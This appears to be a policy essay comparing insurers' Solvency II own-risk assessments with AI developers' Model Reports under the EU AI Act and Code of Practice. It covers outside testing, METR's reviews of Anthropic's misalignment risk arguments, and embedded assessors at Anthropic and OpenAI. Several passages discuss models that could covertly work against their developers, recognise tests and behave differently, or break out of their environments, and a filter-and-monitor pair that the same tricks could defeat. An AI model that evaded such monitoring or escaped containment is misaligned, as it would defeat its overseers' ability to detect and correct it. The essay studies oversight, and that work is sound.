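The honest forecast does better on average, but the rival looks better 60% of the time. A developer that forecasts a couple of dates for each of four risks wouldn't produce enough forecasts in a year to separate skill from luck, especially as one strong new model might reach several tiers at once. The AI Office has access to every Signatory's Framework and could score all their forecasts together. It would have to watch how developers decide whether a model has reached a tier, because a developer could protect its record by finding that a model fell just short.

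In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project compared their own scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. They found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The best score on a coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the forecast of $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model's intended central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published. The two curves differed because the chart the group originally shared contained an error.

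A developer that had used this result in February as a measure of its own past accuracy would have pushed its forecast dates back. But by November, the estimated speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. Past errors are therefore more useful for deciding how wide a forecast range should be than for deciding whether to move the date earlier or later. The early end of that range matters most for a safeguard that takes nine months to build.

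## Checking the report: insurers' key functions and METR's review of Anthropic

An insurer's projections and a developer's forecasts both depend on assumptions that the people who chose them may be slow to question. At an insurer, colleagues do most of the questioning before the supervisor sees the ORSA. A developer that has signed the Code must also have outsiders test the model, but no outsider has to review the argument in the Model Report before the AI Office receives it.

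### The four key functions

Solvency II requires every insurer to have risk management, actuarial, compliance and internal audit functions. Each is usually a department in a large company but may be a single person in a small one.

The risk management function normally carries out most of the ORSA, so it is more an author than a reviewer. At the flood insurer, it listed the risks, commissioned the engineers' study and calculated that the insurer needed €340 million.

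Under EIOPA's Guideline 11, the actuaries check the money set aside for claims. Suppose the flood insurer has set aside €700 million. In the first draft of its ORSA, its own funds of €390 million are €16 million above the level the board's limit requires. If the €700 million is too low by just over 2%, that margin is gone. An actuary who notices that builders' prices are rising faster than expected could therefore change the ORSA's conclusion without looking at the flood study.

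Article 48 of the directive also requires the actuaries to contribute to the risk modelling behind the ORSA and to give the board an opinion on the insurer's underwriting policy and reinsurance. At the flood insurer, they would comment on whether the reinsurance contract for losses between €120 million and €200 million is adequate. But if they helped to build the flood model, they can't give an independent view of it.

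The compliance function advises the board on the law and assesses the effect of legal changes. It could check that the draft report contains the four items in Article 306. It might also warn that parliament is considering compulsory flood cover, which would add thousands of homes in the valley to those the company insures.

Internal audit evaluates whether the insurer's system of governance works, and the ORSA is part of that system. Auditors would check that the engineers' figures reached the report unchanged, that the risk team followed the ORSA policy, and that somebody carried out last year's action plan, but they wouldn't normally recalculate the flood loss. They report their findings to the board, which decides what to do about them. EIOPA also expects an insurer to consider weaknesses in its own governance when it assesses its overall solvency needs, so an audit finding about poor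 claims data belongs in the ORSA.

All these people work for the company whose risks they check. The delegated regulation has rules meant to protect them from pressure. Nobody may influence them in a way that compromises their objectivity, they have unrestricted access to the information they need, and they must report major problems to the board promptly. Their bonuses can't depend on the results of the departments they oversee. Internal auditors normally may not perform any of the other three functions. The "fit and proper" test for directors also covers the people responsible for key functions.

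These rules can't make an employee as independent as an outsider. The flood insurer's head of risk may still hope to become chief executive. But the company can't respond to an awkward audit finding by abolishing internal audit, because the law requires it to have an internal audit function.

### No outside review of the ORSA

Neither Article 45 nor EIOPA's guidelines require anyone outside the insurer to review an ORSA before it goes to the supervisor, though some companies hire consultants anyway. The ORSA record must still be good enough for an outsider to evaluate.

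From January 2027, Directive (EU) 2025/2 requires an auditor to examine the balance sheet in an insurer's solvency and financial condition report. Insurers publish that report every year, unlike the ORSA supervisory report, which the audit does not cover. Small and non-complex insurers and captives are exempt unless their member state decides otherwise, and a member state may extend the audit to other parts of the public report.

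The audit helps a reader of the ORSA indirectly. An auditor will have examined the assets and provisions behind the flood insurer's €390 million of own funds, because that figure comes from its balance sheet. The auditor won't have examined the choice of stress tests, the plan to buy reinsurance or the €340 million need, which is the denominator of the 115% ratio.

Under Article 72 of the directive, auditors must also promptly tell the supervisor about anything they discover during their work that could lead to a breach of the SCR, rather than leaving the insurer to report it.

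### Outside testing under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can do without them for a risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must treat the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

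To count as independent, evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and the developer must not control their conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The definition presumably allows a fee, since few organisations could do this work unpaid. It would be hard to argue that an evaluator was independent of a developer that provided most of its income.

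Under Appendix 3.4, developers give internal and external evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, as appropriate, its written reasoning and internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). They also provide relevant information, such as the system prompt and past results, and enough computing power and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

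For a release on Monday 1 March 2027, the invented developer's outside testers would have to start by 1 February. In its reasons for proceeding, the developer wrote that specialist testers had found no reliable way round the safeguards in three weeks. Three weeks is only 15 business days, so the developer should either give the testers another week or explain why they didn't need one.

The developer may not store or analyse outside testers' inputs to the model, or the model's answers, without the testers' permission. Otherwise, it could block only the exact questions they used and not similar ones.

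Testing continues after release under Measure 3.5. The developer gives an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable model versions on the market, the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning. It publishes its criteria for selecting evaluators. It may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing users' data. It can't delay publication by more than 30 business days without an exceptional reason, such as that publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

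Under Measure 7.4, the developer gives the AI Office the evaluators' pre-release results with the Model Report, in which it also explains why it chose them. But the developer has to include the evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication of their findings.

All this concerns tests of the model, which are only part of the evidence in a Model Report. An outside team could repeat the invented developer's laboratory experiment with new volunteers and attack its filter without being asked whether the second tier should begin at 40%, or whether a 22% success rate with safeguards is low enough. An insurer's reviewers do consider such questions, although they work for the insurer.

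### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR has reviewed the reasoning in several of Anthropic's reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's argument that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July.

METR worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and described its review as relatively lightweight. It could judge whether the argument held if Anthropic's facts were right, but it had no access to Anthropic's systems to check those facts, such as whether the monitoring worked as the report described.

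Anthropic built its argument from eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. Several others are that severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm. Two are that if misalignment did exist, the company's safeguards would be likely, or at least somewhat likely, to prevent a catastrophe. The section also contains a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

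METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to their alignment training and Anthropic's safeguards. But it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

This last criticism affects how much a reader should learn from the rating. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% probability that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods always produce a "low" rating when the risk is low, but also produce one in half the cases where the risk is high, the rating should reduce that probability only to about 11%. If they make that mistake in one out of ten high-risk cases, the probability should fall to about 2%. METR didn't estimate this error rate, and probably couldn't have.

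METR's reason for agreeing also matters, because safety that depends on limited capability weakens with each stronger model, whereas good monitoring might keep working for a while. If Anthropic relied on the same reason in a Model Report, it should name a substantial gain in capability as a condition that would invalidate its justification.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public Risk Report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving reviewers the full text. Anthropic had done so before, supplying drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also saw the full text of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the redactions against four criteria.

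Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback and did not change their conclusions. This is some evidence that the company acted in good faith on this occasion. A veto is still a serious weakness in an outside check, because readers might never learn about a review that a company had blocked.

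METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An insurer's internal auditors might well have caught the miscounted answer before the board saw the draft, but assessing the survey's design required someone who knew the subject.

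METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in both cases, but largely on the basis of its own reasoning. A supervisor that looked only at whether METR agreed would have missed most of the reviews' value.

METR had much better access for its November work on automated research. It received a private version of the August Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic, and it could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss. The October reviewers saw much less, but readers could follow everything they wrote. Better access may often mean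 that reviewers can publish less of their evidence, because the most informative evidence about a company's research is also what its competitors would most like to see.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before the November work, Anthropic changed how it deals with evaluators. On 15 October it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has given up its veto, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights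 to publish.

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task.

| Assessor | Host | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks from the company's models and practices | Employee-like access, no veto, narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
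| METR | OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks, no pay |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it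 won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rules on publication are also tighter at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*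 (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce has a stricter limit. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The Hugging Face break-in involved one, so the published findings will leave out the kind of model that has caused the most trouble. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

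Goodfire's work is useful but a weak example of an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

One advantage of OpenAI's narrow tasks is that they give the reviewer specific claims to check. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they rarely make structured, standard claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Apollo's assignment is to check four such claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting control. Apollo may conclude that a claim is false or that it can't tell. METR's broader role at Anthropic lets it pursue any problem it finds, but makes it harder for a reader to judge what six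 people had time to examine and what they left out.

### Insiders who can leave and outsiders who can't see

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers should work inside the company. They have usually received a finished model shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In a June progress report, METR (2026) likewise found periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at release.

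For example, an outsider who tested Anthropic's public product would have found the biology filters working, because the faulty setting that left them off affected contractors. An embedded assessor might not have thought to ask for a list of every route to the model and try each one, but only someone inside could have done so.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's published reviews have been too critical to support the suggestion that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The objection about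 revocable authority is much stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a public authority, and a bank can't remove them.

METR's position at Anthropic is closer to that of an insurer's internal audit function, which also has wide access and detailed knowledge of the firm. Unlike the insurer's auditors, whose role is backed by law, METR relies on an agreement, and the prospect of losing access could make an assessor more cautious even if nobody mentions it. Developers could reduce this pressure by signing agreements with a fixed term of several years and publishing their reasons if they end one early.

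Outside evaluators under Measure 3.5 have less to lose, and the limit on delays gives them more freedom to publish. But they see only the model and whatever else the developer shows them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second team can repeat an outsider's test of a public model, but it would need the same access as an embedded assessor to repeat that assessor's reading of confidential records.

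It would make sense for a developer to use outsiders for the tests that others should be able to repeat, and embedded assessors to review the argument as a whole. The assessors should be free to send their unredacted findings to the AI Office. Companies redact mainly to keep secrets from competitors, which is a weak reason to withhold findings from the AI Office because Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect confidential information. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms don't appear to give assessors a duty like the one insurers' auditors have under Article 72 of Solvency II. Until the terms include one, the AI Office may have to ask for the full findings itself.

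## What happens when a report is deficient: capital add-ons and the AI Office's powers

If an insurer's board and auditors, or a developer's outside testers, miss a weak assumption, the supervisor is the next likely to catch it. An insurance supervisor can then ask questions, order the insurer to redo the work or improve its governance, and in some cases raise its capital requirement. The AI Office can ask questions too, and it can also test the model, require safeguards, take the model off the market and fine the developer.

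### From the ORSA to a supervisor's questions

Article 36 of the Solvency II Directive requires supervisors to regularly review whether each insurer complies with the law, what risks it faces and how well it can assess them. Supervisors use the ORSA supervisory report in this review, along with the insurer's annual figures, inspections and meetings with its managers. They then decide which insurers need the most attention in the coming year.

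For this purpose, an ORSA is most useful because it shows the supervisor what the company believes about itself. If the flood insurer assumes an average claim of €25,000 and its latest accounts show €29,000, the supervisor would first ask why they differ. An ORSA that left out the valley would be more worrying than one with a high flood figure, because it would suggest that the managers don't know where their largest risk is.

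When EIOPA reviewed the first ORSAs in 2017, it wanted boards to be more involved and insurers to get better at covering all their risks, designing stress tests and working out how far they deviated from the standard formula's assumptions. In February 2026, it revised its guidelines on the supervisory review, adding sections on business model analysis, joint on-site inspections and early intervention (EIOPA, 2026). Business model analysis suits the ORSA well, because a supervisor could use it to ask the fast-growing insurer for small businesses why its growth plan takes its solvency ratio below the floor its own board set.

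If the answers are poor, the supervisor can require the insurer to repeat all or part of the assessment. It can also demand better governance, such as more staff for the risk management function, an outside review of the flood model, or a director who understands catastrophe risk. Article 36 lets supervisors require insurers to fix weaknesses found in the review. These steps should resolve most deficiencies, since an insurer that has corrected its assumption and acted on the result has little left to fix.

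### Why the ORSA can't set the capital requirement

Under Article 45(7), which EIOPA reproduces, the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". The SCR can change only under Article 37, which covers capital add-ons, or a few provisions on groups and their subsidiaries.

An insurer's own calculation of its overall solvency needs does not set its legal capital requirement, partly because insurers make this calculation for different purposes. If it did, an insurer that chose a cautious figure to get a high credit rating would face a higher legal requirement, which its owners could lower by becoming less cautious. The rule also removes one reason to write a flattering report.

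But Article 45(7) only stops the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) from changing automatically. The supervisor may still use what it reads as evidence. The last item in the supervisory report covers how far the SCR fails to reflect the insurer's risks, which is nearly the same question a supervisor has to answer under Article 37.

### The grounds for an add-on

Article 37 allows a capital add-on on four grounds, which EIOPA's *Statistical update CAO* uses to sort its figures:

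- The insurer's risk profile deviates significantly from the assumptions of the standard formula.
- Its risk profile deviates significantly from the assumptions of its internal model.
- Its system of governance deviates significantly from the legal standards.
- Its risk profile deviates significantly from the assumptions behind certain adjustments and transitional measures that make its liabilities look smaller.

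Each ground has further conditions. On the first, either the insurer must still be developing an internal model, or the supervisor must conclude that requiring the insurer to use one would be inappropriate or has not worked. On the third, the weakness must prevent the insurer from properly identifying and managing its risks, and other measures must be unlikely to fix it in time.

The delegated regulation sets a percentage test for whether a deviation from the standard formula is significant. The supervisor compares the SCR with the amount that would properly reflect the insurer's risks. If that amount is at least 15% higher, the deviation is significant. If it is between 10% and 15% higher, the supervisor presumes the deviation is significant unless there is strong evidence otherwise.

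The flood insurer has had three different results on this test. Its SCR is €300 million throughout.

| Version of the assessment | Amount that reflects its risks | Above the SCR by |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, with flood and other losses independent | €340 million | 13% |
| After the former claims director's question | €371 million | 24% |
| The same, with reinsurance | €321 million | 7% |

The insurer could have tried to rebut the presumption under the first estimate, but not under the second. Once the insurer has bought the reinsurance, the supervisor no longer has much of a case for a capital add-on, even though the formula is still inaccurate for the valley.

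An add-on for a deviation from the formula or an internal model must raise the SCR enough to cover a loss expected once in 200 years, which is the usual standard. An add-on for weak governance has no such target, so the supervisor sets it in proportion to the risks the weakness creates. The supervisor must review every add-on at least once a year and remove it when the insurer has fixed the problem.

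### How often supervisors use it

Supervisors very rarely set capital add-ons. In 2018, eight national authorities had add-ons in place for 21 insurers. In 2019, nine authorities had them for 19 of the 2,816 insurers under Solvency II, or about one in 150 (EIOPA, 2021). EIOPA also reported that the number fell further in 2020, when two authorities that had set add-ons before no longer did. No group had an add-on in 2019 or 2020.

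Few insurers have a capital add-on, but the add-ons are usually large. In 2020, they came to less than 0.1% of the total SCR of all insurers using the standard formula, but 25% of the SCR of those that had one, according to EIOPA (2021). Individual add-ons ranged from 1% to 86% of the insurer's SCR, and all but one raised it by at least 10%, as one would expect from the percentage test.

EIOPA now publishes the add-on figures in a dashboard that breaks them down by country, type of insurer and ground for the add-on. The grounds can overlap. In 2021, one non-life insurer had an add-on both because the formula didn't fit its risks and because its governance was weak. That combination is unsurprising, since a company with poor risk management is less likely to notice that the formula doesn't suit it.

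One possible explanation for these low numbers is that supervisors are solving most problems with questions and lighter measures, as the directive intends. Recital 27, which William Fry's *EIOPA Publishes First Report on the Use of Capital Add-ons* (2018) quotes, calls the add-on exceptional, to be used only when other measures are ineffective or inappropriate. It also says that "exceptional" refers to the individual insurer's situation and doesn't limit how many add-ons a market may have.

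The other explanation is that some supervisors avoid add-ons because they take a lot of work and may end in court. EIOPA's *Report on the use of capital add-ons during 2018* (2019) stressed that national authorities should use add-ons when needed and in similar ways. After their use fell in 2020, EIOPA promised to look closely at proposals for using them more efficiently, which suggests it was not sure that the numbers were low for good reasons. The count alone can't show why so few add-ons are used, because it leaves out cases such as an insurer buying reinsurance after a difficult meeting with its supervisor.

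### Does honesty cost an insurer capital?

An insurer has to report where its risks deviate from the standard formula, and a significant deviation is a ground for a capital add-on, so a candid insurer seems to give its supervisor a reason to impose one. Insurers worried about this before Solvency II applied. Gründl and Gal (2013), in *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment within the Solvency II Framework*, described their "fear of what ORSA might bring about".

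Gründl and Gal thought the fear came partly from vagueness. An insurer can't judge whether it deviates from the formula's assumptions without knowing what those assumptions are. They proposed that EIOPA describe a "standard insurer", which would translate the formula's probability distributions into characteristics that anyone can observe. For flood risk, the description might state what share of the insured buildings stands on low ground. The flood insurer and its supervisor could then easily see that the insurer is unusual. EIOPA has since published the formula's assumptions, which partly meets this demand.

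Clearer assumptions make the result of a candid ORSA easier to predict, but candour can still count against the insurer. The 13% in the flood insurer's first estimate would have given its supervisor a presumption to work with. Leaving the risk out is more dangerous, though, because the supervisor has the sums insured in each zone and can ask for addresses, so it may well discover the concentration in the valley by itself. The insurer's failure to identify its largest risk would then also point to weak governance. A candid insurer can report the deviation and its remedy together, and a credible remedy makes an add-on less likely because the law treats add-ons as a last resort.

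This argument is weaker for risks that only the insurer can see, such as quietly relaxed rules for accepting new customers. A dishonest insurer could leave such risks out of its reports for years without being caught.

### The AI Office's four powers

AI developers have no Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) to which a regulator could apply a capital add-on. The AI Act instead gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, four powers over providers of general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists them as requesting information, obtaining access to models to evaluate them, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines.

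The first, in Article 91, lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance (European Commission's *Article 91*). The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act doesn't fix the length of the deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent. A provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its contents.

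A request under Article 91 is useful even after a Signatory has sent the AI Office its Model Report, because misleading answers to a request can be fined. If the invented developer made a careless claim in its Model Report, the AI Office could formally ask about that claim, and a careless answer would be punishable in itself. Article 91 also applies to Meta and other companies that haven't signed the Code and owe no Model Report.

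Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board of member states, to investigate a systemic risk or to assess compliance when the information it has gathered isn't enough. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending an alert, if a simple majority of its members support it. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of its members authorise this, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

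Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91* presents these requests as a way to enforce the provider's obligations. As adopted in 2024, Article 93 allows a request for risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A badly argued Model Report wouldn't be enough by itself, so the AI Office would first have to test the model or have somebody else test it. The provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

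Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. A company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, withheld information or access, or failed to carry out a measure under Article 93.

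An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets the procedure for evaluations and fines. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes its rules, including how experts are chosen, how a provider gives access to its model, and how the provider can see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. The rights to see the file and respond protect providers from hasty decisions, but they also slow down the process of imposing a fine.

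### Breaking the Code and breaking the Act

All these powers enforce the Act. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission can't fine a company simply for departing from it.

Suppose the invented developer sends an update of its Model Report three weeks after confirming it, without the interim report that would have given it extra time. It has missed the Code's deadline of five business days, but the Act has no such deadline, so the delay breaches the Code and probably not the Act. Now suppose the developer never assessed whether its model could help with cyberattacks. It has ignored one of the four risks that the Code names, and it has almost certainly also failed to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks under Article 55 of the Act, for which the Commission could fine it.

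Conversely, a developer might follow every Measure in the Code and still overlook a serious risk that a competent company would have found. The Commission could find that the developer had infringed the Act, but it would struggle to show negligence given that compliance. The Commission also takes into account the commitments a provider has made under the Code when it sets a fine.

EIOPA's guidelines have a similar status in insurance. An insurer that departs from a guideline hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it does break the law if its ORSA leaves out any of the three assessments that Article 45 requires.

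### The first requests

The AI Office spent the year before August 2026 receiving information from providers and holding what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere came at the end of that period. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about them before they became public. According to a report carried by Euronext, an official said the Commission would see whether it had to follow up "more formally", which it gained the power to do on 2 August.

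It first used that power three weeks later, on 24 August, in requests titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, thought they were not as simple as the title suggested. He described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that the Office now expected providers to have their documents ready.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, explained the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by humans or AI, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It also asked how much access they give to external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. Separately, it asked more than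 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. This probably explains why Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, although only some of them received the safety questions.

A complete Model Report should already answer most of those safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months, so the August requests may have gone mainly to companies that had told it less. She didn't name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request.

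The August requests are linked to the summer's incidents mostly by timing. Borak noted that they followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but the AI Office would probably have sent a first round of questions that month anyway. By October the link was explicit. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The European Commission said the panel held a special meeting that day on loss of control, how well humans can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the same day that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks.

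According to Euronews, the two companies had volunteered some material before then, but it did not satisfy the AI Office, which turned to formal requests. In November it asked both companies for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

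By 6 December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such research.

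Some groups want the AI Office to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, ask EU leaders to follow the requests with the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. The second demand is stronger, because a fine based on a provider's own account of an incident would be hard to defend in court, and a recall based on one would be harder still.

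Sources differ on when a company can be fined for ignoring a request. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, wrote that the Commission can fine a company for a refusal alone. According to Euractiv, a company would risk a fine only if it also ignored a second request. Both may be right if the Commission can fine immediately but uses a "simple" request as a first warning, as it does in competition cases.

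### One unsupported assumption in both regimes

If the former claims director had never joined the flood insurer's board, the ORSA report would have treated flood losses as independent of all other losses, without giving evidence, and put the company's capital need at €340 million.

The invented developer makes the same kind of mistake. It protects its biology model with a filter that stops 90% of dangerous answers, followed by a monitor that stops 90% of the dangerous answers that reach it. In its Model Report, the developer multiplies the two failure rates and concludes that only 1% get through. But it has tested the filter and monitor only separately. If the same tricks tend to work against both, the monitor may miss, say, 60% of what the filter lets past, and 6% of dangerous answers would reach the user.

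Either supervisor could spot the assumption on a first reading and ask about it the next day. The insurer's supervisor requests ten years of claims data, which the company already has. The data show the correlation of 0.2, and calculating the corrected need of €371 million from the formula takes an afternoon. The supervisor then asks what the company will do. If it buys the reinsurance for €2.5 million a year, the matter can end there, perhaps three months after the report arrived, and the supervisor makes a note to check next year that the board asks better questions.

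If the insurer refuses, the supervisor can require an internal model for flood risk and impose an add-on of €71 million until the model is ready. The SCR would then be €371 million. Own funds of €390 million would still cover it, but they drop to €330 million, or 89% of the new requirement, when the subordinated loan falls due. The insurer would then be breaking the law and would have two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six to carry it out. To avoid this, it would have to raise €41 million, which at 8% costs about €3.3 million a year. The reinsurance was cheaper, so the possibility of an add-on may be enough to make the insurer buy it.

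Nobody has tested the two safeguards together, so the AI Office has no data to request. It can ask the developer to run that test, and an honest developer would discover the 6% within weeks. The developer would then have to update its Model Report and, if the risk was no longer acceptable, add safeguards or restrict the model.

If the developer insists that 1% is right, the AI Office has to do its own evaluation before it can require any mitigation under Article 93. That means consulting the AI Board, finding experts, agreeing on access and running the tests.

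| | Insurance supervisor | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| When it can first ask | Within days of the report, which may be months before the loan falls due | Within days of the report, when the model is normally already on sale |
| How it checks the assumption | Claims data and inspections | New tests by the developer, or an evaluation under Article 92 |
| What it can impose | A better assessment, better governance, an internal model, an add-on | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
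| What it doesn't have | A quick way to prove that an add-on is a last resort | A fixed standard for how many dangerous answers are too many |

The AI Office's final powers, which include recall, are more drastic than an add-on. An insurance supervisor can also withdraw a licence, but it would never do so over a correlation of 0.2. A recall would be proportionate to some faults in a Model Report, because the model itself may be dangerous. The AI Office's difficulty is that it has few measures between asking a question and evaluating the model, whereas an insurance supervisor can match an add-on to the size of the error, to the nearest million.

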